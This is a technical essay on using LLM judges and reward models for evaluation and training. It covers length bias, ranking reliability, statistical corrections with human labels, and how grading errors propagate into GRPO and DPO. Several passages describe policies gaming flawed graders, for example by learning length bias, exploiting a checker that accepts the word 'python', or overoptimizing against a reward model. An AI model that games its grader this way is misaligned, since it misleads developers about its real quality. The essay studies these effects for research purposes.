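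Suppose the model's overall term is −0.2, $\phi$ is 0.8 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Leaving aside the instruction term, the judge would prefer the model's answer with probability $\sigma(-0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.76) \approx 0.60$. Without the length term, the probability falls to $\sigma(-0.2) \approx 0.45$, which puts the model slightly below the baseline instead of above it.

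The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its ordinary win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. The length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers moved up 20 places in AlpacaEval's ranking.

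Length-controlled win rates are still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on how long its developers told it to make its answers. The method also corrects only for biases that someone has already identified and can measure in the answers.

### Arena-Hard and AutoEval

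Arena-Hard is a harder benchmark of the same kind. It uses 500 difficult prompts selected from Chatbot Arena, and a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with a baseline answer from another version of GPT-4 (*Replacing Judges with Juries*, 2024). The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then analyses the two candidates and gives a verdict (*JudgeBench*, 2024). *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, reports 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings at a cost of $20 per model.

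Arena now publishes model-graded scores on its leaderboards. It introduced AutoEval on 30 July 2026 to provide what Arena calls "immediate, calibrated model ratings" while human votes accumulate. AutoEval covers text, vision, image and code, and Arena says it can rank a new model in hours instead of days. The grader is a reward model, so Arena has to calibrate its raw scores before they can be compared with ratings from human votes. Later human votes provide a regular check on AutoEval's ratings, which a fixed set of 500 prompts lacks.

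### Good rankings from weak verdicts

The 98.6% for Arena-Hard concerns the order of whole models, whereas the 85% for MT-Bench concerns single comparisons. A judge can do poorly on single comparisons and still rank models well, because random errors partly cancel. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60% of prompts, and a judge matches the human choice only 65% of the time, with its errors spread evenly. It will choose A on

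$$0.60 \times 0.65 + 0.40 \times 0.35 = 53\%$$

of prompts. The judge understates A's lead, but over several thousand prompts it will almost certainly put A first. If its errors consistently favour B, however, it may put B first however many prompts it grades.

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2025), in *JuStRank*, therefore assessed judges by the rankings they produced. They compared the rankings from 48 combinations of judge model and grading method with a leaderboard based on human votes, and found that how well a judge does on single verdicts can differ from how well it ranks. Han and Kim tested whether rankings are safe even when verdicts are not, as many readers had concluded from this line of work. They used five judges on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models, and specified in advance what would count as success.

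They measured agreement on single comparisons with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For rankings they used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and falls as more pairs of models appear in opposite order. For the 23 pairs of models where human votes showed a statistically significant winner, they also counted how often each judge found a significant winner and how often that winner matched the humans' choice.

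| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Tau with human ranking | Significant winners that matched the humans' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 7 of 14 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku fit the optimistic reading, with low kappas and nearly correct rankings. A tau of 0.889 means two of the 36 pairs of models were in the wrong order. Luna put 15 pairs in the wrong order. The median tau was 0.67, well below the 0.8 threshold Han and Kim had set for stable rankings. The kappas probably make the judges look worse than they are, because the sample excluded human ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. The low scores of the larger Claude models show only that their preferences were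 further from those of Arena's voters, who may have been wrong.

Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's models, so some of its errors were systematic and more verdicts would not have helped. When Han and Kim repeatedly drew samples of up to 100 verdicts for each pair of models, Luna failed to settle on the humans' winner for 16 of the 23 pairs. Flash-Lite and Haiku needed only 25 verdicts to do so for 22 of the pairs, and eight of those pairs needed more than 25 human votes.

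Adding a second judge had limited benefit. Flash-Lite and Haiku agreed on 23 winners, one of which was wrong. Requiring Luna to agree with either of them removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. In Arena's study, when all twelve judges agreed, the human voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. A single human vote is noisy, so the judges weren't necessarily wrong in the other 39.4% of cases, but their unanimity is weaker evidence than twelve independent opinions would be.

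Rankings are less reliable in some subjects than in others. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that rank correlations between judges and human panels on marketing ideas were typically 0.35 or less, and that changing the judge often reordered the models.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives an extreme case in which an accurate judge reverses a ranking. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions using its own answers as the key, and all the models under test are right whenever the judge is right. The models can then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong. On those questions it marks correct answers as mistakes, so the best model comes last. More generally, the paper proves that a judge that is right a fraction $r$ of the time can misstate a model's score by up to $1 - r$ in either direction. With 85% agreement, two models must be more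 than 30 points apart to guarantee the right order.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

A developer can estimate the judge's bias by having people grade a small sample of the same kind of answers. Suppose the judge gives the new model a win rate of 62% on 5,000 prompts. On another 300 prompts, drawn at random from the same source, the judge gives it 60% and people give it 54%. The judge's figure is 6 points too high on those 300 prompts, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 6 = 56%.

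In general, let $\tilde{s}$ be the judge's verdict on an answer and $s$ the human one, each 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With $N$ prompts that only the judge graded and $n$ that both graded, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j),$$

and its variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(\tilde{s})}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(s - \tilde{s})}{n}.$$

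Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. The first term of the variance shrinks as the judge grades more prompts, which costs little. The second term depends on the number of human labels and on how often the judge and the humans disagree about individual answers.

Suppose they disagree on 60 of the 300 prompts, with 39 wins from the judge that the humans scored as losses and 21 the other way round. The variance of the difference is $0.20 - 0.06^2 = 0.1964$, and the standard error of the corrected estimate is

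$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2356}{5000} + \frac{0.1964}{300}} \approx 0.026.$$

The corrected interval is about four times as wide as the one for the judge alone, and almost all of its width comes from the 300 human labels.

| Method | Estimated win rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 5,000 prompts | 62% | 60.7% to 63.3% |
| Humans alone, 300 prompts | 54% | 48.4% to 59.6% |
| Judge corrected by subtraction | 56% | 50.8% to 61.2% |
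| Weighted average of the last two | 55.1% | 50.6% to 59.7% |
| Judge corrected by its error rates | 57.4% | 49.6% to 65.2% |

The judge alone gives a precise answer that is probably wrong. The subtraction just barely rules out that the new model is worse than the old one, which the human sample alone can't do. Dorner and colleagues also describe the weighted average, with weights chosen to minimise the variance. With the right weights, it is never less precise than human labels alone, and here it is about as precise as 450 human labels.

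Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the method in the last row. It uses the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of good answers it recognises as good, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of bad answers it recognises as bad:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the judge's raw score. In the example, the judge recognised 141 of 162 human wins and 99 of 138 human losses, so $q_1$ is 0.87 and $q_0$ is 0.72.

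An imperfect judge makes the differences between models look smaller. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a model that is right 50% of the time scores 60% on average, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The models stay in the correct order if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. *LLMs Judging LLMs* shows that this is guaranteed for two-level grades but not for grades with three or more levels.

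Correcting by error rates gives a wider interval here than subtraction, but unlike subtraction, it stays valid if the human-graded sample contains a different share of good answers from the main test. This matters when a team labels a sample once and reuses it for months. The method still requires the judge to make the same kinds of mistake in both sets, and a judge's mistakes can depend on which model wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that correcting two models with one shared sample can greatly exaggerate the difference between them. Some uncorrected comparisons in that study were right, but only because the judge happened to misjudge both models by the same amount.

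If human labels are available, a developer may do better to use them directly. Lee and Zeng's correction gives lower variance than human grading alone only if the judge is accurate enough. A judge that is equally good at recognising good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data met the condition for lower variance, although GPT-4.1 mini did on the easier AlpacaEval. If a team knows only bounds on a judge's error rates, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a way to estimate the true score from them.

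### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on all such corrections. They assume that each answer is simply right or wrong, that the human-labelled answers are a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased and uses only the scores, not the content of the prompts. The best possible saving then depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, $n$ human labels are worth at most

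$$\frac{n}{1 - \rho^2}$$

labels without the judge.

The paper also shows that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right. In that case, the judge can at most double the value of the human labels, so a team that would need 1,000 human labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

The judge helps so little because its mistakes are at least as common as the failures it is supposed to find. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time, with its errors split evenly between flagging correct answers and passing wrong ones. In 100 answers, the judge flags ten as wrong, but five of those are correct, and it misses five of the ten real failures. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels is about 0.2, so 300 human labels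 combined with the judge's verdicts give about the same precision as 374 human labels alone.

In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express its confidence as a probability increased the saving somewhat, but it still stayed below a factor of two for models at least as good as the judge. This limit does not apply when judging an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit rises to eight. A developer testing a new model that may be better than any available judge does not have this advantage.

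### What measurement asks of a grader

First, the score must be valid, meaning that it tracks what the published claim is about. A judge that agrees closely with Chatbot Arena's voters is a valid measure of what those voters like, which may differ from what is true. In July 2026, Arena added a leaderboard that adjusts for factual accuracy as well as human preference. A training grader mainly needs to give a strong signal for comparing responses to the same prompt, whereas a published win rate of 62% is misleading if the real figure is 56%, even if the judge ranks the models correctly.

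Scores also have to be comparable over time. On 12 October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that an LLM judge would replace simple rules for deciding when an AI agent had made a mistake in running a command. The rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures. Arena changed the score's formula at the same time and renamed the score from Bash Recovery to Bash Reliability, which signals that the new numbers shouldn't be compared with the old ones. A developer who changes judges can keep scores comparable by having the new judge regrade the old models' stored answers.

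Readers also need to know how large the error is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues want published intervals to include the uncertainty from the human-labelled sample as well as from the test prompts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* recommends randomising the order of answers and reporting bias separately for different parts of the data. *Creativity Benchmark* recommends publishing the criteria, the score on each criterion and the variation between judges. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* warns that when judges are pooled without allowing for their different reliability, more data can make an evaluation "more confidently wrong".

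Finally, people should be able to inspect the reasons for a verdict, which is an argument for using LLM judges rather than reward models. A written explanation lets a reader notice that a judge has accepted a faulty calculation or rewarded a repeated list. But it can also persuade readers to agree with the judge. When Zheng and colleagues showed voters GPT-4's reasons for disagreeing with them, the voters found the judgement reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Evaluators who use human labels to check a judge should therefore collect those labels before showing anyone the judge's explanation.

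## Which grading errors matter for measurement and which for training

Suppose a judge grades a model's four answers to one prompt 7, 7, 7 and 7, and its four answers to another 6, 7, 7 and 8. Both sets average 7, so they count equally towards the model's mean score. GRPO compares each answer only with the others to the same prompt, so the four 7s produce no update. The other set has a standard deviation of about 0.71, which makes the advantages −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update makes the model more likely to write the answer graded 8 and less likely to write the one graded 6. Adding 2 to all eight grades would raise both averages to 9 without changing either update.

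A mean score depends on the level of the grades, while a training update depends on the differences between them. Grading errors can therefore make the mean badly wrong without harming training, or send training in the wrong direction while barely changing the mean.

### Four errors in one grade

A grade can be written as what the answer deserves plus four errors:

$$s = q + a + b + cf + \varepsilon.$$

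The deserved grade is $q$. The term $a$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, as when a judge is too lenient on medical questions. The bonus $b$ goes to all answers from one model. The feature $f$ could be length in hundreds of words, in which case $c$ is the bonus per hundred words. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is random noise that averages to zero. Subtracting one grade from another removes every term they share, so how much an error matters depends on which answers a method compares.

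| Error | Mean score of one model | Two models on the same prompts | GRPO on the policy's own answers | Preference pairs from different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant for a prompt | Biases the score unless lenient and harsh prompts balance | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |
| Bonus for one model | Biases the score | Biases the comparison | Cancels | Can reverse labels, and the policy learns the favoured style |
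| Bonus for a feature | Biases the score | Biases the comparison if the models differ in that feature | The policy learns the feature | The policy learns the feature |
| Random noise | Averages out | Averages out of mean scores, but pulls win rates towards 50% | Mostly slows learning | Makes some labels wrong |

A judge that is 2 points too lenient on medical questions makes a model look better at medicine than it is. If two models answer the same questions, both gain 2 points and the difference between them is still right. The 2 points also cancel in GRPO, unless they push grades to the top of the scale. Answers that deserve 8, 9, 9 and 10 would then all receive 10, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

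A judge that favors one model's answers biases comparisons between that model and others, and grading more prompts does not reduce the bias. If a judge adds half a point to answers from its own model family, a model from another family has to be half a point better to get the same score. In GRPO, the policy writes all the answers in a group, so they all receive the same bonus, and it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean score.

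That assumes the bonus is exactly the same for every answer, which is unlikely. Judges usually grade without seeing a model's name, so the bonus must come from the text. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five strong reward models and found biases towards particular models' styles, as well as problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. If some of a policy's answers match a favoured style more closely than others do, the bonus differs within the group, and training pushes the policy towards that style.

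A judge's constant bonus for one model's answers no longer cancels when developers build preference pairs from different models' answers. If one answer deserves 7.3 and another 7.0, but the judge adds 0.5 to the weaker answer because of the model that wrote it, the label is wrong. DPO then makes the weaker answer more likely relative to the better one, and the policy learns whatever distinguishes the favoured model's answers. The rule-made pairs in Olmo 3 are the extreme case, because the label depends only on which model wrote each answer. If the current policy wrote both answers in a pair, a constant bonus raises both scores equally and cancels.

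A judge's bias towards a feature such as length causes problems in both measurement and training. Suppose a judge adds half a point per hundred words. Two models that both average 300 words get the same average bonus, so the comparison stays fair. If one of them averages 500 words instead, it gains a one-point advantage over the other. Evaluators can estimate that advantage and remove it afterwards, as length-controlled AlpacaEval does.

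Now suppose the four answers in a GRPO group deserve grades of 6, 7, 7 and 8, but the worst is 600 words longer than the others and gains 3 points on them as a result. The grades become 9, 7, 7 and 8. The average rises only from 7 to 7.75, but the advantages are now 1.51, −0.90, −0.90 and 0.30, so training reinforces the worst answer most.

If a grader favours long answers, the policy learns to write longer ones, so the error grows as training proceeds. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for long answers in the data. Answers also get longer in training with rubrics. In one case the paper describes, criteria requiring something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers to a prompt tended to meet more of them.

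In evaluation, an error like this does damage in proportion to how often its trigger appears in the answers being tested, but a policy in training can learn to produce a rare trigger often. Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic tasks with deliberately faulty checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect graders, reports that a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" left accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. An evaluator testing a model that almost never wrote "python" in its arithmetic answers would hardly have noticed the same fault. The policy did not learn to exploit a fault that worked only half the time.

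Egashira and colleagues also found that the direction of the error matters in training. Checkers that consistently rejected certain correct answers had effects similar to random noise, but those that consistently accepted certain wrong answers could stall training or ruin the policy. In measurement, the two errors shift the score by equal amounts in opposite directions, so a judge that passes five wrong answers and fails five right ones still gives the correct total.

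### Random noise

Evaluators can reduce random noise in an average score by grading more answers. If the noise in each grade has a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the average over 5,000 prompts has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{5000}$, or about 0.014.

Training also averages noise, though less directly. Suppose the deserved grades in a large group have the same spread as 6, 7, 7 and 8, and the judge adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the grades rises from 0.71 to $\sqrt{0.5+1} \approx 1.22$. GRPO divides by this larger standard deviation, so the part of each advantage that reflects quality shrinks to about 58% of its size without noise. The rest is random, and much of it cancels over thousands of prompts. The policy still moves in the right direction on average, but more slowly.

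Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the effect for graders that mark answers simply as right or wrong. Let $J$ be the share of right answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their simplified model of GRPO, the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{right}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma},$$

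where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers gradually die out. If it is zero the policy drifts, and if it is negative wrong answers take over. As long as $J$ is positive, its size affects how fast the policy improves and not where it ends up.

The correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend for win rates divides by the same quantity, $J$. The judge in the earlier example recognised 87% of good answers and 72% of bad ones, so it accepted 28% of the bad ones and $J$ is 0.87 − 0.28 = 0.59. An evaluator has to know $J$ to recover the true win rate. For training, $J$ only has to be positive, although a larger value makes training faster.

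The result assumes that the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right and that training is unlimited, but real runs stop sooner. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' programming experiments with $J$ at 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6% when most were acceptances of faulty ones. Without noise, it reached 20.8%.

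Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In another study in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30%, although $J$ was still 0.4.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the more optimistic results, partly because some supposedly noisy datasets still contained correct labels. The wrong labels in its experiments came from the model's own mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, these labels lowered average accuracy on five maths benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Such errors do not average out over training, because the same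 wrong answer earns the reward every time the question comes up.

### Telling similar answers apart

Evaluators often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a large set of answers. A judge can do fairly well on this check and still be poor at comparing answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and four Llama-written answers to each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores supplied with the data.

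The overall correlation was 0.47. To find out where it came from, Landesberg split each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. The deviations contain the within-prompt signal, the part that helps a judge tell better from worse among answers to one prompt. Their correlation with the reference deviations was only 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so the overall correlation breaks down as

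$$r = \sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}\; r_{\text{within}}.$$

With $r_{\text{within}}$ at 0.27, the second term is about 0.06, so nearly all of the 0.47 came from agreement about which prompts generally got good answers.

That kind of agreement doesn't help in best-of-four selection, where a model writes four answers and a judge picks one to show the user. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice, and captured 21.0% of the improvement a perfect selector would have achieved over random choice. One reason was that it used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied, compared with 16% under the reference scores.

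An easier test would have hidden the problem. The dataset also included a deliberately bad answer to each prompt. When Landesberg added those answers, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the judge captured 67.2% of the possible gain, although it was no better at separating the other four answers.

Across five judges, recalibrating the scores without changing their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the gain from selection almost unchanged. This kind of calibration can correct a published score, but it adds no information about which answer to pick because the ranking stays the same.

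Pairwise grading recovered much of the missing signal when the judge had only two answers to compare. On 7,000 matched pairs, asking GPT-5 which answer was better reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the captured share of the possible best-of-two gain from 21.1% to 61.2%. These figures are inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. The benefit disappeared in a stricter test that used all six pairings of four answers. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1 mini captured 26.2% of the possible gain with pointwise scores and 12.3% with pairwise verdicts. GPT-5 captured 79.8% and 68.6%, respectively, but on only 40 prompts.

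Landesberg did not train any models, so did not measure how well these judges would work as a source of rewards. GRPO also relies on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so a weak within-prompt signal is a warning sign. But training averages over many groups of answers, so a judge that often fails to pick the best of four could still slowly improve a policy. A weak signal can also be enough to rank whole models, as it was for two of the judges in Han and Kim's study.

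In on-policy training, all the answers to a prompt come from the same model, and they are usually harder to tell apart than answers from different models. Feng and colleagues compared the two cases on 650 questions. For each question, they collected six answers from six models of very different ability and another six from Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. They counted how often a judge's verdict on a pair changed when they swapped the order of the answers.

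| Judge | Inconsistent on answers from six models | Inconsistent on answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The human figures come from a sample of 50 questions and also include disagreement between people, because different annotators saw the two orders. Even so, the annotators found similar answers harder to compare, and in a separate timing test people took 10.4 minutes per pair for similar answers and 7.3 for less similar ones.

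The choice between pointwise and pairwise grading also matters more when answers are similar. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores agreed with its own pairwise verdicts 68.5% of the time on answers from six models, but 32.5% on answers from a single model. A test on the varied answers would make the judge look much more consistent than it would be when grading one policy's answers in training.

Judges were inconsistent partly because they changed their criteria from one pair to the next. Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair, which reduced the rate of inconsistent verdicts by 16.1%. A fixed rubric may therefore help in training, although consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

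### Accuracy and reward variance

Developers usually choose reward models by their accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a model puts in the right order. Razin and colleagues' results on reward variance suggest why this can be a poor guide to training. Accuracy depends only on which answer in a pair scores higher, whereas reward variance also depends on the size of the gap:

$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

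where $y$ and $y'$ are two answers that the policy writes independently to the same prompt.

Suppose a policy nearly always writes one of three answers, and a reward model scores them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in the correct order. The reward model gives 1.000 to an excellent answer that the policy almost never writes. Its accuracy is perfect, but the policy hardly changes because switching among its usual answers gains almost nothing. Razin and colleagues proved a lower limit on how long a policy in this position takes to improve. The limit holds because, when rewards vary little across the policy's usual answers, the slope of the training objective is close to zero, and so are the higher derivatives that would let the slope steepen as the policy moves.

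The theorem applies most directly to methods that keep the size of the gaps between rewards, which GRPO does not. Razin and colleagues used RLOO for their main experiments, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers and does not divide by the spread of the rewards.

They trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and treated the scores of ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward, because human grading would have been too expensive. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of preference pairs, some written by the policy and some by other models. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps in the true reward without changing the order of the answers. All the rewards were on the same overall scale.

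| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

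The perfectly accurate reward with smaller gaps improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from the imperfect models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward. Accuracy, averaged over both kinds of answers, had a correlation of −0.40 with that improvement, and a combination of accuracy and variance had a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation does not show that accuracy is generally harmful, because there were only six reward models and one was designed to be perfectly accurate with low variance.

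The five trained models also show the risk of testing a grader on answers that don't come from the policy. The one trained only on other models' answers was the most accurate of the five on such answers and the least accurate on the policy's own. Standard benchmarks use answers from other models, so someone relying on one would have picked this grader. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to encourage reward hacking.

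High variance is not enough for training either. In a further experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's scores the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with them. Best-of-n selection, by contrast, depends only on the order of the answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

*RRC* (2026) reports a related gap between ranking and scoring. It compares a standard reward model with a generative one, which states its preference in words, with both trained on the same preference data. The generative model was much better at choosing between two answers. But when its probabilities for each choice were used as rewards, the trained policy improved only slightly more than it did with the standard model. If a generative model reasons before stating its preference, its probabilities often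 end up close to 0 or 1, so they no longer reflect how much better one answer is than the other.

### Errors that are harmless or helpful

Accuracy also counts every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Princeton group, analysed which mistakes slow a policy's training. In the kind of simple policy it studied, an answer tends to gain probability when its reward is above the policy's current average, and it gains faster if the policy already produces it often.

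Two kinds of error are therefore usually harmless in training. If the policy's answers average 6 and a grader gives a 4 to an answer that deserves a 2, training still makes that answer less likely. If the policy almost never writes a particular answer, a wrong reward for it has little effect. In evaluation, giving an answer a 4 instead of a 2 raises the reported score.

Some grading errors can even speed up learning. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy whose best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre answer was initially much more common than the best one, the policy first put nearly all its probability on the mediocre answer and stayed there for a long time. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. This error helps only if the policy sometimes writes the best answer, and it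 is less useful when the two answers are so similar that learning one makes the other more likely.

Partial credit can cause the same problem. The bicarbonate reply that gave the right dose without an explanation earned 0.70 from its rubric, which is useful information in an evaluation. In training, the same score might keep a policy that nearly always writes such replies from learning to explain the dose.

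Shang and colleagues tested the idea with prompts that imposed two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. They gave a small Qwen model either half a point for each constraint it met or a full point only for meeting both. When one constraint was initially much easier for the model, it could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were about equally hard, both schemes tended to work well. In some cases with very unequal constraints, however, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

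They also tried to build a better accuracy score from the theory. It ignores a wrongly ordered pair if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average, since training would discourage that answer anyway. Across four policies and 13 reward models, this version usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did. Its correlation with the improvement in true reward was still below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. A developer may still have to run the training to find out whether a reward model works well for training a particular policy.

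### AlpacaFarm's two annotators

In an early experiment, *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulated annotator and deliberately made its training labels less reliable than its evaluation verdicts. They wanted a cheap way to test methods of learning from human feedback, so they combined 13 versions of an annotator, using several language models and prompts, to imitate a pool of crowdworkers. The simulated pool agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another human did. The researchers reversed 25% of its choices at random for training but none for evaluation.

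Their reason for leaving the noise out of evaluation was that it would not change the ranking of the models. Suppose the annotator prefers a model's answers to a baseline's on 60% of prompts. If it then reverses a quarter of its choices, the win rate becomes

$$0.60 \times 0.75 + 0.40 \times 0.25 = 55\%.$$

The model is still ahead, but the flips have cut its lead over 50% from 10 points to 5. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so detecting the smaller lead with the same confidence takes about four times as many prompts.

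Dubois and colleagues added noise to the training labels because human labels are inconsistent. When they trained on human labels, win rates rose at first and then fell as training over-optimized the policy for the reward model's score. Labels from the noisy pool of annotators reproduced that fall, but labels from a single GPT-4 annotator with consistent preferences did not, which gave the false impression that longer training would keep helping.

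People then compared the trained models with Davinci003, an OpenAI model that served as the baseline. The trained models had all been produced with PPO, starting from the same fine-tuned LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters.

| Labels used in training | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Simulated pool with 25% of labels reversed | 43% |
| One consistent GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
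| Human annotators | 55% |

Training on the noisy simulated labels brought no improvement, while training on the consistent GPT-4 labels brought a gain of 6 points. The flips may not explain the whole difference, because the noisy labels also came from a varied pool of annotators instead of a single one.

The noise probably did more harm than it would have done in evaluation because it passed through a reward model. The reward model learned from the reversed labels, and PPO then trained the policy on that model's scores. Any mistakes the reward model learned became a fixed part of its scores, which can turn random errors in the labels into systematic errors in the rewards that the policy meets repeatedly. Dubois and colleagues suspected that inconsistency in human labels degrades reward models in a similar way.

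The noisy annotator was still useful for its original purpose. The simulation's ranking of methods and models had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking based on human feedback, so researchers could use the simulation to choose a training method and then collect human labels for the final model.

The human win rates are biased too, because the crowdworkers preferred longer answers and training made the answers longer. Picking the best of 16 raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters, and PPO raised it further. The PPO model trained on human labels scored higher than ChatGPT, 55.1% to 52.9%, but Dubois and colleagues attribute this mainly to having told ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters. Crowdworkers both labelled the training data and judged the test answers, so part of the rise from 44% to 55% may reflect longer answers rather than better ones.

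## What happens when a model is trained against a grader

In AlpacaFarm, training against a reward model improved the answers for a while and then made them worse. The reward model stayed the same while the answers it scored changed. A grader's accuracy is an average over a fixed set of answers, but a policy in training moves towards whatever scores highest, including answers the grader overrates.

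Suppose a grader scores a model's answers from 1 to 10 and gets 99 in every 100 right. The other one is a poor answer that deserves a 3 but gets a 10, and no correctly scored answer gets more than a 9. This raises the model's mean score by only 0.07, so it barely affects an evaluation. But if the model writes $n$ answers to each prompt and we keep the one the grader scores highest, we keep a poor answer whenever there is one among them. The probability of that is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 4% for $n = 4$, 15% for $n = 16$ and practically 100% for $n = 1{,}024$.

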